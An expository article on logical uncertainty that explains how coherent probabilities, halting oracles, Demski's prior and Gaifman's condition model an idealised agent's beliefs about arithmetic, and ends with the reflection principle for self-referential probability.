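# Logical uncertainty and oracle models: how halting and reflective oracles represent an agent's reasoning about mathematical facts

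## What is logical uncertainty, and why bring in an oracle?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth is already determined by mathematics or by a program's code. Someone with this uncertainty lacks only computation, unlike someone unsure of tomorrow's weather, who lacks observations. The subject draws on probability theory, mathematical logic and the theory of computation. Its main question is which degrees of belief make sense for a reasoner who has not worked out all the consequences of what it accepts. Much of the work studies idealised agents, which exist only as mathematical definitions and have unlimited computing time or access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer program can answer in general.

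A short program that anyone can read would print the googolth (10^100th) decimal digit of pi, but no computer could finish running it in a reasonable time. If a ticket paid $1 when the digit is odd, most people would call 50 cents a fair price, which treats the probability of an odd digit as one half. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes formalizing that probability as the field's primary goal.

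As Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, this is one particular digit of pi and was not drawn at random, so the probability of one half does not come from any randomness in pi. People readily give each of the ten possible values a probability of 1/10 without a proof that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. Such a proof would not help much anyway, because it would describe long-run frequencies and would not settle what this digit is. Yuan's other example is a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. The prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that N is prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Noticing that the last digit is odd doubles this probability, so a piece of arithmetic is a good reason to change the belief.

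### Why the ordinary Bayesian agent has no such doubt

A Bayesian agent holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and revises them by conditioning on what it learns. The usual argument for obeying those laws is about betting. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls an agent's degrees of belief coherent if no series of bets made in accordance with them loses in every possible state of the world. But pi has the same digits in every possible state of the world. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the googolth digit of pi is odd. An agent who would buy or sell the ticket for 50 cents is sure to lose 50 cents by buying if the digit is even, or by selling if it is odd. The agent can rule out a sure loss only by pricing the ticket at exactly what it will pay, $0 or $1, so coherence seems to require certainty about every mathematical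 truth. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

The same conclusion follows from the axioms, with no bookmaker in sight. For probabilities on sentences Yuan gives three, where ⊤ is a sentence that is true by logic alone:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The third axiom, with ⊤ for φ, gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1, so a contradiction has probability 0. Now let A be the conjunction of the axioms that some proof of φ uses, and suppose the agent gives A probability 1. Since A implies φ, the sentence A ∧ ¬φ is a contradiction and has probability 0. So P(A ∧ φ) = P(A) = 1, and φ also has probability 1. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so it applies even to a calculation of the googolth digit, which is an extremely long proof of that digit's parity.

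An agent that gives each parity a probability of one half runs into trouble if the rest of its reasoning stays the same, as an example on the LessWrong page shows. Whichever parity is wrong contradicts mathematics, and a contradiction implies everything, including that the agent will win $1 billion. The agent gives the wrong parity a probability of one half, so it should value the bet at $500 million or more. This argument relies on deductions the agent cannot perform. To get from the wrong parity to the billion dollars, it would first have to refute the wrong parity, which is the computation it has not done. A theory of logical uncertainty therefore needs a rule for how far an agent may reason from an assumption that might, for all it knows, be contradictory.

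### Attempts to loosen omniscience

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a person's probabilities can change as they think, without new evidence, and called these dynamic probabilities. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed judging coherence by what a person actually knows, so that someone can coherently assign a probability below 1 to a theorem they don't know is true.

Garber came to the problem in the early 1980s from the philosophy of science. In 1915 Einstein counted an oddity in Mercury's orbit as evidence for his new theory of gravity because the theory explained it, though astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century. But if the evidence e already has probability 1, then P(h | e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h, so old evidence can never support a new theory. Garber argued that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory entails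 the orbit. A logically omniscient agent could not make this mathematical discovery, because it would already know everything the theory entails. Garber also thought it absurd to hold logical and empirical ignorance to different standards. In his view, not knowing the first prime above one million should be no worse than not knowing the number of books in the Library of Congress.

Garber found the earlier proposals unsatisfactory. In a model much like Good's, an agent who learns that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then adjusts its other beliefs as well as it can. It can adjust them in many ways, so the model doesn't determine whether the probability of h rises, falls or stays the same. In Einstein's case, P(e) was already 1, so P(e | h) was too, and learning the entailment changes no probabilities. Garber also objected that making coherence relative to a person's knowledge keeps little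 of the mathematical structure that made probability attractive.

Garber made the agent's language small. For a given problem, the agent lists the sentences it cares about and treats each as an atom, a unit with no internal structure. "h entails e" is one of these atoms. The possible states of the world are all the ways of marking the atoms true or false, so "h entails e" is false in some of them even if h does logically entail e. Garber added one rule to make the atom behave like entailment: the probability that A and "A entails B" both hold must equal the probability that A, B and "A entails B" all hold. A theorem shows that some probability function obeys this rule and still gives every such entailment atom a value strictly between 0 and 1, except in the trivial case where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

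The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, gives a numerical example. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that at height zero the formula gives the right area for a flat ring, as a correct formula must. If the student had put a probability of 0.1 on the formula being wrong and still passing this check, the probability that it is correct rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. Every statement involved is mathematical, and the update is ordinary conditioning.

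Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argued that approaches like Garber's cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that a classical Bayesian solution was available all along. If so, the example of Einstein and Mercury is a poor reason to give up omniscience. But the agent still has to price the ticket on the digit of pi, and Garber's method has a different weakness there. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, notes that anyone can label one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave the two uncorrelated. Such a distribution doesn't help with reasoning about logic. Garber's atoms are better because they obey the extra rule. But someone has to add by hand any other logical relations the agent should respect, and adding all of them brings omniscience back.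 Garber's theorem shows that an agent can be somewhere between meaningless labels and omniscience, but it doesn't determine where a good reasoner should be.

### Coherent probabilities and Gaifman's theorem

The logician Haim Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, instead kept the logic intact and worked out what probabilities on sentences look like. Rudolf Carnap had earlier defined probabilities for a small language without "for all" or "there is". Gaifman allowed a full first-order language, which has both and can express most of mathematics.

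The standard example of a theory in such a language is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include an induction axiom for every property the language can express. PA proves the result of every finite calculation, including the googolth digit of pi. But Kurt Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, some sentences are independent of it, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes them. The usual example is the sentence that expresses PA's own consistency.

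A complete extension of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains PA and decides every sentence. PA has many complete extensions because some sentences are independent of it. From here on, coherent probabilities are probabilities on sentences that come from a probability distribution over the complete extensions of a theory. A theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman connects this definition to the three axioms. If an assignment P gives every sentence of a theory T probability 1, then P satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a distribution over models of T (mathematical structures in which T holds) such that P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn at random.

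One direction is easy, since the probability that a sentence is true in a randomly drawn model obeys all three axioms. For the other, we go through a list of the sentences and randomly decide whether each is true, using its probability given the decisions so far. Any contradictory combination has probability 0, so this process yields a complete extension with probability 1. That extension has a model by Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the one about independence).

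So an agent with coherent probabilities over PA can still be unsure which model of PA is the true one. It might give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 would go to nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and in which some infinitely large number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If the agent comes to accept that PA is consistent, it conditions on that sentence and rules out those models. It has no doubt about the digit of pi, because every model of PA agrees on it.

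How much uncertainty about arithmetic is possible depends on which models the distribution may range over. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, use worlds that all share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in empirical matters, such as whether the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads. Every sentence of pure arithmetic therefore gets probability 0 or 1, and "PA is consistent" gets 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) applies the approach to higher-order logic and works out when beliefs about finitely many sentences extend to suitable probabilities on all of them. In 2004, Gaifman returned to the limited reasoner and proposed requiring coherence only over a restricted set of sentences at a time, an idea similar to Garber's small languages.

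Gaifman and Snir also proved that making a probability function less dogmatic makes it harder to define. They call a function dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, since no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. An agent that wants to rule out fewer possibilities therefore needs probabilities further up the scale of complexity, and fairly soon no computer can compute them.

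### Machines, halting and oracles

To say exactly what computers cannot do, we need a definition of a program. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, has a finite table of rules and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols. For anything a present-day computer can calculate, there is a Turing machine that can also calculate it, given enough time. Some Turing machines halt with an output, while others run forever.

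The halting problem is to tell whether a given program halts or runs for ever on a given input. If a program H could solve it, H would always stop and correctly report "halts" or "runs for ever" for any program and input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H reports "halts", D loops for ever, and otherwise D stops at once. When D is given its own text, it halts only if H reported that it runs for ever, and it runs for ever only if H reported that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

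The same trick, called diagonalisation, shows that no program can estimate coherent probabilities for all sentences. Suppose some program could estimate, to within 1/4, the probability of any sentence under a coherent assignment that gives PA's axioms probability 1. We could then write a program Q that has access to its own text (a standard construction allows this) and estimates the probability of "Q outputs 1". If the estimate is at least 1/2, Q outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1. Q's run is a finite calculation, so PA proves which output it gives. The true probability of "Q outputs 1" is therefore 0 if Q outputs 0 and 1 if Q outputs 1. In both cases the estimate is off by at least 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can achieve the ideal that Gaifman's theorem describes, however long it runs.

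An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query an outside device at any point and use the answer in its later steps. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. With a halting oracle, a machine can produce coherent probabilities over PA, for instance by drawing a complete extension of PA at random.

A halting oracle is powerful but limited. A machine can learn the parity of the googolth digit with one query about a program that computes the digit and halts only if it is odd. One query also settles whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program that searches for an exception halts only if there is one. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has a different form. The machine can query whether such a pair exists beyond any given number n, but it would have to do so for every n, and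 no general method that uses a halting oracle settles all claims of this form. The oracle also cannot determine whether machines that use it halt, because the same diagonal argument applies when D has the oracle.

An ordinary program can approximate a halting oracle. It starts with the guess that a given program runs forever, then runs that program and changes the guess if that program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right. But if the program being tested is still running after a trillion steps, we can't tell whether the guess is final. Logicians call a quantity limit-computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, even if we can't tell when they have settled. By the limit lemma, a classical result, the limit-computable yes-or-no questions are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can decide.

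A probabilistic Turing machine can toss fair coins, so it has a probability for each possible output rather than the single result of an ordinary machine. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because the machine might never halt. For example, a machine that outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 0, and gives no output with probability 1/2.

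### The case for the idealisation, and against it

With an oracle, we can ignore how much time and memory computation takes, so any remaining difficulty must come from something else, such as sentences the axioms leave open or an agent's attempts to reason about itself. If no machine with a halting oracle can do a fixed task, no ordinary program can either, because an ordinary program is just an oracle machine that never consults its oracle. But if an agent can do something with an oracle, we still know little about what it could do in an hour on a real computer.

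The standing objection to oracle models is that logical uncertainty comes entirely from limited computation, so a theory that starts by assuming unlimited computation may have thrown away its subject. A version of this complaint came up in 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers read three MIRI papers, two of them on logical uncertainty. One reviewer observed that methods which enumerate all proofs take exponential time. Another thought that behaviour in the limit was the wrong thing to worry about and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably with the computer it actually has. A third remark was that a system could meet the standard in one of the papers and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. These reviewers were considering slow but ordinary algorithms, and the objection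 can only be stronger against an oracle, which no computer could imitate.

Soares agreed that the algorithms were not practical but said they were not meant to be. The aim was to extend ideal Bayesian reasoning to things like the outputs of programs. The existing ideals were already uncomputable, and they still gave no account of how to reason about a mathematical conjecture. One reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that if those rules approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work very well either. That seems a good reason to want to know what the ideal is, at least where the obstacle is self-reference, which more computing power does not remove. It is a weaker defence of any particular ideal. The limit lemma does not add much to that defence, because it guarantees that computable guesses will converge on the halting oracle's answers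 but does not bound their error at any given time.

The objection is correct for the ticket on pi. An agent with a halting oracle needs only one query to decide whether to pay nothing or the full dollar. It can still be unsure about the sentences PA leaves open and about what other agents with the same oracle will do, since the oracle does not cover those agents. The reflective oracle, a device that may answer some questions at random, is an attempt to deal with them. Explaining a price of 50 cents requires a theory of reasoners with limited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers one that needs no oracle, a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language such as PA's and refines them over time.

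## What can an agent with a halting oracle believe about mathematics?

An agent with beliefs about mathematics mostly needs to know what can be proved, and it can learn this from a halting oracle by asking about programs that search for proofs. To find out whether PA proves a sentence φ, the agent asks about a program that goes through all possible proofs from PA's axioms and halts if it finds a proof of φ. PA proves φ if and only if this program halts. To find out whether some extra sentences are consistent with PA, the agent asks about a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from PA and those sentences together.

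Conversely, an oracle for provability in PA can be used to decide whether a program halts. In *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author cousin_it does this by asking the oracle whether PA proves that the program halts. If the program halts, the record of its run amounts to a proof, though a long one, so the oracle answers yes. If it never halts, the oracle answers no, as long as PA proves no false statements of this kind. This works even when PA can't prove that the program runs forever.

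Commenters on the post explained why the proviso matters. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a provability oracle for it would answer yes to every question. Consistency isn't enough either, because PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory that proves the search for a contradiction in PA halts. For PA itself, a provability oracle is equivalent to a halting oracle. An agent with an oracle for PA's theorems can therefore also determine whether a statement is a theorem of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, by asking whether PA proves that a search for a ZFC proof of it halts.

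### Building a complete extension at random

The agent now knows which sentences PA proves and which it refutes. It can settle the independent ones by tossing coins, so long as it never accepts a contradiction:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, for instance by length and then alphabetically. Let T₀ be the axioms of PA.
2. At step n, ask the oracle whether Tₙ₋₁ is consistent with φₙ, and whether it is consistent with ¬φₙ.
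3. If it is consistent with only one of them, add that one to get Tₙ.
4. If it is consistent with both, toss a fair coin. Add φₙ on heads and ¬φₙ on tails.

The process can always accept at least one of φₙ and ¬φₙ. If each contradicted Tₙ₋₁, then Tₙ₋₁ would prove both ¬φₙ and φₙ, so it would be inconsistent. We assume PA is consistent, and each step preserves consistency. Let T be the set of all sentences the process accepts. T decides every sentence. It is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use finitely many sentences, and some Tₙ would contain them all. So T is a complete, consistent extension of PA.

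Let P(φ) be the probability that φ ends up in T. P is coherent because it comes from a distribution over complete extensions. If PA proves φ, then ¬φ always fails the consistency test, so P(φ) = 1.

If φₙ is independent of PA, its probability is at least 1/2ⁿ. Some complete extension of PA contains φₙ, and a run agrees with that extension on its first n choices with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, because each choice is either forced or has probability 1/2. The same holds for ¬φₙ, so P(φₙ) is at most 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Only sentences that PA refutes therefore have probability 0, which no evidence could raise.

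With the oracle, a machine can calculate P(φₙ) exactly by going through the 2ⁿ possible sequences of coin tosses and counting those that lead to φₙ. By the limit lemma, the probabilities are limit-computable. The approximating program treats a set of sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction, and it searches longer for each new estimate. The estimate of P(φₙ) depends on only 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 combinations of the first n sentences and their negations. Each combination can change from "consistent so far" to "contradictory" only once, so the estimate changes at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 times. We have no bound on how long the last change might take.

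*Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. It also points out that a program can approximate such a distribution and still give arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it can run that computation. For example, suppose the list in the approximation above begins with "the googolth digit of pi is 0", then "the googolth digit of pi is 1", and so on up to 9. A program that has run long enough to establish that these exclude one another, but not long enough to compute the digit, gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/512 for both 8 and 9. People give each of them 1/10. The program will eventually be right, but its earlier estimates are no help in pricing a bet on the digit.

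Without an oracle, the probability that the coin tosses would yield a complete extension of PA is zero. Randomness can do some things that algorithms cannot. *Forbidden Information* gives the example of producing long strings that cannot be compressed to half their length, which is easy with dice. But it also cites a theorem by Stephan (2006) that if a sequence of coin tosses is random in the standard technical sense, and a program can compute a complete extension of PA from it, then a program can also solve the halting problem from it. By a result from 1956, the probability of tossing a sequence from which a program can solve the halting problem is zero. The process therefore needs an oracle, although a weaker one, the consistent guessing oracle, would be enough.

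### Even odds that PA is consistent

Let C₁ be the sentence "PA is consistent" and let C₂ be "PA together with C₁ is consistent". Both are true of the standard numbers. Suppose they come first and second on the list.

At step 1, C₁ is consistent with PA because it is true. Its negation is also consistent with PA, because Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the agent accepts that PA is inconsistent. PA with an extra axiom must then be inconsistent too, so the agent must also accept ¬C₂. If it lands heads, the agent accepts C₁. By Gödel's theorem, PA together with C₁ cannot prove its own consistency, which is what C₂ expresses, so the agent tosses a second coin.

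| Coins | C₁ | C₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | accepted | accepted | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | accepted | rejected | 1/4 |
| Tails | rejected | rejected (forced) | 1/2 |

So P(C₁) = 1/2 and P(C₂) = 1/4. If the list continues with "PA together with C₁ and C₂ is consistent" and further sentences built the same way, the tenth has probability 1/1,024, even though all ten are true.

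The probabilities depend on the order of the list. If C₂ comes first, the agent tosses a coin for it. On heads it accepts C₂ and must therefore accept C₁, and on tails it tosses again for C₁, so now P(C₂) = 1/2 and P(C₁) = 3/4. The arithmetic is the same in both orders, and it is hard to see what would make one of them right.

The agent gives C₂ a probability of 1/4 at step 2 even though it has already learned that C₂ is true. Its first question at step 1 was whether PA is consistent with C₁, and the oracle reported that it is, which is what C₂ states. The procedure uses the oracle's reports only to find out what PA can and cannot prove, and discards what they reveal about the numbers.

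### Demski's prior

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) replaces the fixed list with a random grammar that builds sentences symbol by symbol, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones. The process runs forever, keeping each new sentence if it is consistent with those already kept and discarding it otherwise. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is eventually kept. Theorems have probability 1 because they never contradict the kept sentences and will eventually come up. The process starts with no axioms, so an agent with this prior learns PA by conditioning on it.

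Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, restates the prior by giving each sentence a weight of 2^(−length). This guarantees a sentence a much higher minimum probability than the list did. If we write sentences in binary, a 20-bit sentence could be around position one million on the list, which guarantees it a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000. Hahn's version guarantees it about one in a million, because that is the chance that it is the first sentence drawn.

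The consistency test still needs a halting oracle, but Demski gives a program that approximates the prior without one. To estimate the probability of φ, the program draws sentences until it gets φ or ¬φ, spends a limited time looking for contradictions, and backtracks when it finds one. Then it records whether it got φ or ¬φ and starts again with a longer time limit. Undetected contradictions become rarer as the limit rises, so the proportion of runs that end in φ converges to φ's probability under the prior.

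PA has infinitely many axioms, and a prior could give each one a high probability but give all of them together a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with first formally stating a requirement that rules this out: any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should have a probability above 0. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version of the prior, by Garrabrant, Demski and Benja Fallenstein, that draws random Turing machines instead of random sentences. A machine can keep printing forever, so a single draw can add infinitely many axioms.

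Paul Christiano found a problem with the way these priors handle statistics, which Hahn's note explains with an example. Suppose the agent learns that exactly 90 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, are true, and knows nothing else about them. It should give each one a probability of about 0.9. But nearly all of the prior probability of the 90 per cent claim comes from runs that happened to draw the claim early. Those runs then toss fair coins for the φ's as they come up. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses they have used up all the false ones, and every later sentence has to be true. The φ's with short descriptions come up first, so their probabilities stay at about 0.5. In effect, the agent is confident that cases are unusually likely to be exceptions just because their descriptions are short.

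The workshop proposed several repairs but finished none. The one Hahn found most promising changes the evidence, so that the agent would learn that a φ drawn at random, with simpler ones more likely to be drawn, is true with probability 90 per cent. The language would first need new symbols for the simplicity weights to express this.

### Programs that halt after infinitely many steps

The problem with C₁ also arises for every program that runs forever without PA being able to prove it. Both "this program halts" and its negation are consistent with PA, so the random extension gives both a positive probability. The program halts only in nonstandard models of PA, after an infinitely large number of steps. For any ordinary number t, PA proves that the program has not halted by step t. So the agent may give probability 1/2 to "it halts" and 0 to "it halts within t steps" for every such t. A bookmaker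 who sold the agent a 50-cent ticket on the program halting would never have to pay out, but the agent would not visibly lose the bet at any step.

Gaifman's condition forbids such beliefs. It requires the probability of a universal statement to be the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) as n grows.

If a program never halts and ψ(t) is "the program has not halted by step t", every finite conjunction of these statements has probability 1. Under Gaifman's condition, the universal statement then has probability 1 too, and "it halts" has probability 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* adopts the condition because an agent should be able to become confident in a general law by seeing instances of it. The paper also shows that the condition conflicts with giving every satisfiable sentence a probability above 0,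 though it is compatible with a weaker version of that requirement. Demski's prior meets the stronger version and fails Gaifman's condition. Demski concedes that the probability of a generalization need not approach 1 as the agent sees more instances.

In arithmetic, the consequences go well beyond giving a few sentences probability 0. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's wish for a logic of induction with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that someone could access. They prove that if P satisfies Gaifman's condition, obeys the addition rule for mutually exclusive sentences, and gives probability 1 to PA's theorems, then P gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0.

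The proof builds up from simple sentences to complicated ones. PA proves or refutes any sentence that a finite calculation can settle, so P assigns probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. Now take a statement "there is an x such that ψ(x)", and suppose P already assigns the correct probability to each of ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on. If the statement is true, some ψ(k) has probability 1, and so does the statement. If it is false, every ψ(k) has probability 0, and so does "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)" for every n. By Gaifman's condition, the statement's probability is the limit of these, which is 0. Universal statements follow by negation. For the twin prime claim, the proof first shows that P assigns the correct probability to "there is a pair beyond n" for each n, and then to the claim that this holds for every n.

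This agent has no logical uncertainty left, but its beliefs P are not arithmetically definable. This means that no formula in the language of arithmetic specifies, for every sentence φ and every n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). If there were such a formula, we could use it to write another one, True(x), which holds when x is the code number of an arithmetical sentence and, for every n, the n-th fraction for that sentence lies within 2⁻ⁿ of 1. True(x) would pick out the sentences with probability 1, which are the true ones. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that. The usual device for self-reference gives an arithmetical sentence L that is true if and only if True(x) fails for L's own code number. Since True(x) would hold for the code numbers of exactly the true sentences, L would be true if and only if it were false, which is a contradiction.

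Undefinability is a much stronger condition than uncomputability. Emil Post proved that a set of numbers is definable exactly when some machine can compute it with a halting oracle, an oracle for the halting of machines that use a halting oracle, or an oracle any finite number of levels further up. Probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition are undefinable, so no machine can compute them with any of these oracles.

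Gaifman and Snir encountered this problem in 1982. Their worlds all share the standard numbers, and Mercier and colleagues show that this implies Gaifman's condition. If every object in every world has a numeral, "there is an x such that ψ(x)" can be true only where some ψ(k) is. The 1982 paper says in effect, without proof, that such probabilities are not definable, and then offers a way around the problem. These probabilities are fixed by their values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the thirteenth toss lands heads and the fourteenth does not", so Gaifman and Snir count a probability function as definable if its values on those sentences are. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes arithmetic from the accessible part of the function, when the point of including arithmetic was to have beliefs about richer statements. The 1982 definition may be good enough for predicting coin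 tosses, but it is no use for logical uncertainty, which is about the arithmetic it leaves out.

Their alternative replaces truth with provability, requiring only that PA's theorems get probability 1 and that probabilities add for sentences PA proves mutually exclusive. To show that a limit-computable assignment can meet these requirements, they go through the sentences one by one and accept each unless those already accepted refute it. This is the random construction with the coin always landing heads. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so conditioning does nothing. To get an agent that can learn, they build several complete extensions from different starting observations and take a weighted average. But an average of finitely many extensions gives probability 0 to any sentence that all of them reject, even if it is consistent. The version with coins also meets both requirements and is limit-computable,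 and it gives no consistent sentence probability 0, so it seems the better example of what their weaker rules allow.

They also prove that nothing easier to compute will work. In particular, no program can give estimates that only rise toward P(φ), providing a lower bound at every step. Since P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), rising estimates for ¬φ would give falling upper bounds for φ. Together, the two bounds would determine P(φ) to any desired precision, so the program would be computing coherent probabilities for PA, which the diagonal argument in the previous section rules out.

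Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings, a probability computable only in the limit is as useless as an undefinable one. They contrast it with statistics that are reliable only for large samples, which scientists trust because they know something about how fast the errors shrink. The complaint is fair for anyone who wants to use the numbers, but the difference between limit-computable and undefinable probabilities matters for an agent with a halting oracle. Such an agent can calculate a limit-computable probability to any accuracy it likes, but it can't calculate an undefinable one at all.

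### Other machines that use the oracle

An agent might settle for a weaker condition than Gaifman's by adding to PA all the true statements of the form "this program never halts" and letting the coins decide everything else. Then C₁ and C₂ would both get probability 1, since each is the statement that some search for a contradiction never halts. A machine with a halting oracle can list the new axioms by going through all programs and keeping the ones that run forever.

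The agent can no longer use the halting oracle to test consistency, because a program that searches for a contradiction now has to consult the oracle to find out what the axioms are. That makes the program an oracle machine, and the halting oracle can only determine whether ordinary programs halt.

No use of the oracle gets around this. In the diagonal argument against a program H that solves the halting problem, the program D did the opposite of whatever H predicted for it. If H can use a halting oracle, D can too, and H is still wrong about D. Logicians say that the argument relativises. It does not show that halting oracles are contradictory, because a halting oracle only has to determine whether ordinary programs halt, and ordinary programs cannot consult an oracle.

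Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* describes a higher oracle for machines that use the first one, and then a whole hierarchy of oracles. With the second oracle, the random construction works for the larger set of axioms, and the agent is now right about every program that never halts. But it still has to toss coins for statements of the form "for every x there is a y" that those axioms leave open, and it now cannot judge the machines that use the second oracle.

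The same argument rules out any other way of getting these beliefs from the halting oracle alone. Suppose a machine with the oracle could estimate, to within 1/4, coherent probabilities that give 1 to PA's axioms and to every true statement that a program never halts. We could then give the oracle and these estimates to Q, the program from the previous section that estimates the probability of its own output being 1 and does the opposite. Q consults the oracle finitely many times before it stops. Each answer has probability 1, because PA can prove that a program halts whenever it does, and true statements that a program never halts have probability 1 by assumption. Q's output follows from PA and these answers, so the estimate is wrong by at least 1/2, as before.

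This explains an impossibility that Garrabrant and colleagues mention in their list of what a good reasoner should do. One item, Gaifman inductivity, is that belief in a true statement such as "this program never halts" should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, and eventually all of them. No computable method can do this and have coherent beliefs in the limit. If one could, a machine with a halting oracle could compute its limiting probabilities, and Q would refute them. The prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* satisfies Gaifman's condition but, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, has no computable approximation.

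At a July 2013 workshop, Will Sawin and Demski had proved a stronger result, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) made public. Under weak coherence assumptions, a computable process that becomes certain of every true statement of the never-halting kind must eventually give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime claim has this form. So a reasoner that generalizes well from instances at one level will be confidently wrong about some truths at the next.

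Q itself is the more immediate problem for an agent that shares its world with others. Suppose two agents each have a halting oracle and a copy of the other's program. Each can find out what any ordinary program will do, but neither has a reliable general method for predicting the other, since the other could run the same method and do the opposite of what it predicts. Giving the first agent the second oracle lets it predict the second agent, but the second still has no such method for predicting the first.

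## Can an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities?

An agent that has beliefs about its own beliefs faces a version of the diagonal argument even without a rival. Logicians had already encountered the same difficulty when studying truth.

### Tarski's obstacle

Tarski's theorem rules out an arithmetical formula for truth, and adding a new symbol to the language doesn't get around it. Suppose we add a predicate True, write 'φ' for the code number of φ, and require

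φ if and only if True('φ')

for every sentence φ, including sentences that contain True. Tarski's self-referring sentence, known as the liar, holds exactly when True fails for it, so it contradicts this requirement.

When MIRI announced a new result on this problem in March 2013, it listed the standard responses. The most popular is a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below, so no language has a truth predicate for itself. Another is to accept that some sentences are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. But then no predicate in the language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless sentences about the language itself become undefined along with the liar sentence.

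The new result was in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They replaced truth with the agent's own probabilities, which also give rise to a version of the liar paradox.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an example adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence. She is bad at acting, so she will be promoted if and only if her degree of belief that she will be is below 0.5. If she knows that her degree of belief is 0.3, she can work out that she will be promoted, and she should be certain of it. If she knows that it is 0.5 or 0.8, she can work out that she won't be. Whatever her degree of belief is, knowing it exactly gives her a reason to change it.

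The general principle of introspection, which requires that if P(φ) = x, the agent is certain that its probability for φ is x, fails here. Campbell-Moore shows that introspection contradicts the axioms of probability once a language can express sentences like Alice's. Campbell-Moore considers banning such sentences a poor remedy because the language could then no longer properly express general claims about probabilities.

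### The reflection principle

Christiano and his coauthors weakened introspection very slightly. Take a theory such as PA and add a symbol Pr to its language. P is the agent's actual probability function, and Pr is the symbol the agent uses to talk about it. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

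If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The bounds a and b can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so an agent with P(φ) = 1 is certain that Pr('φ') is above 0.999.

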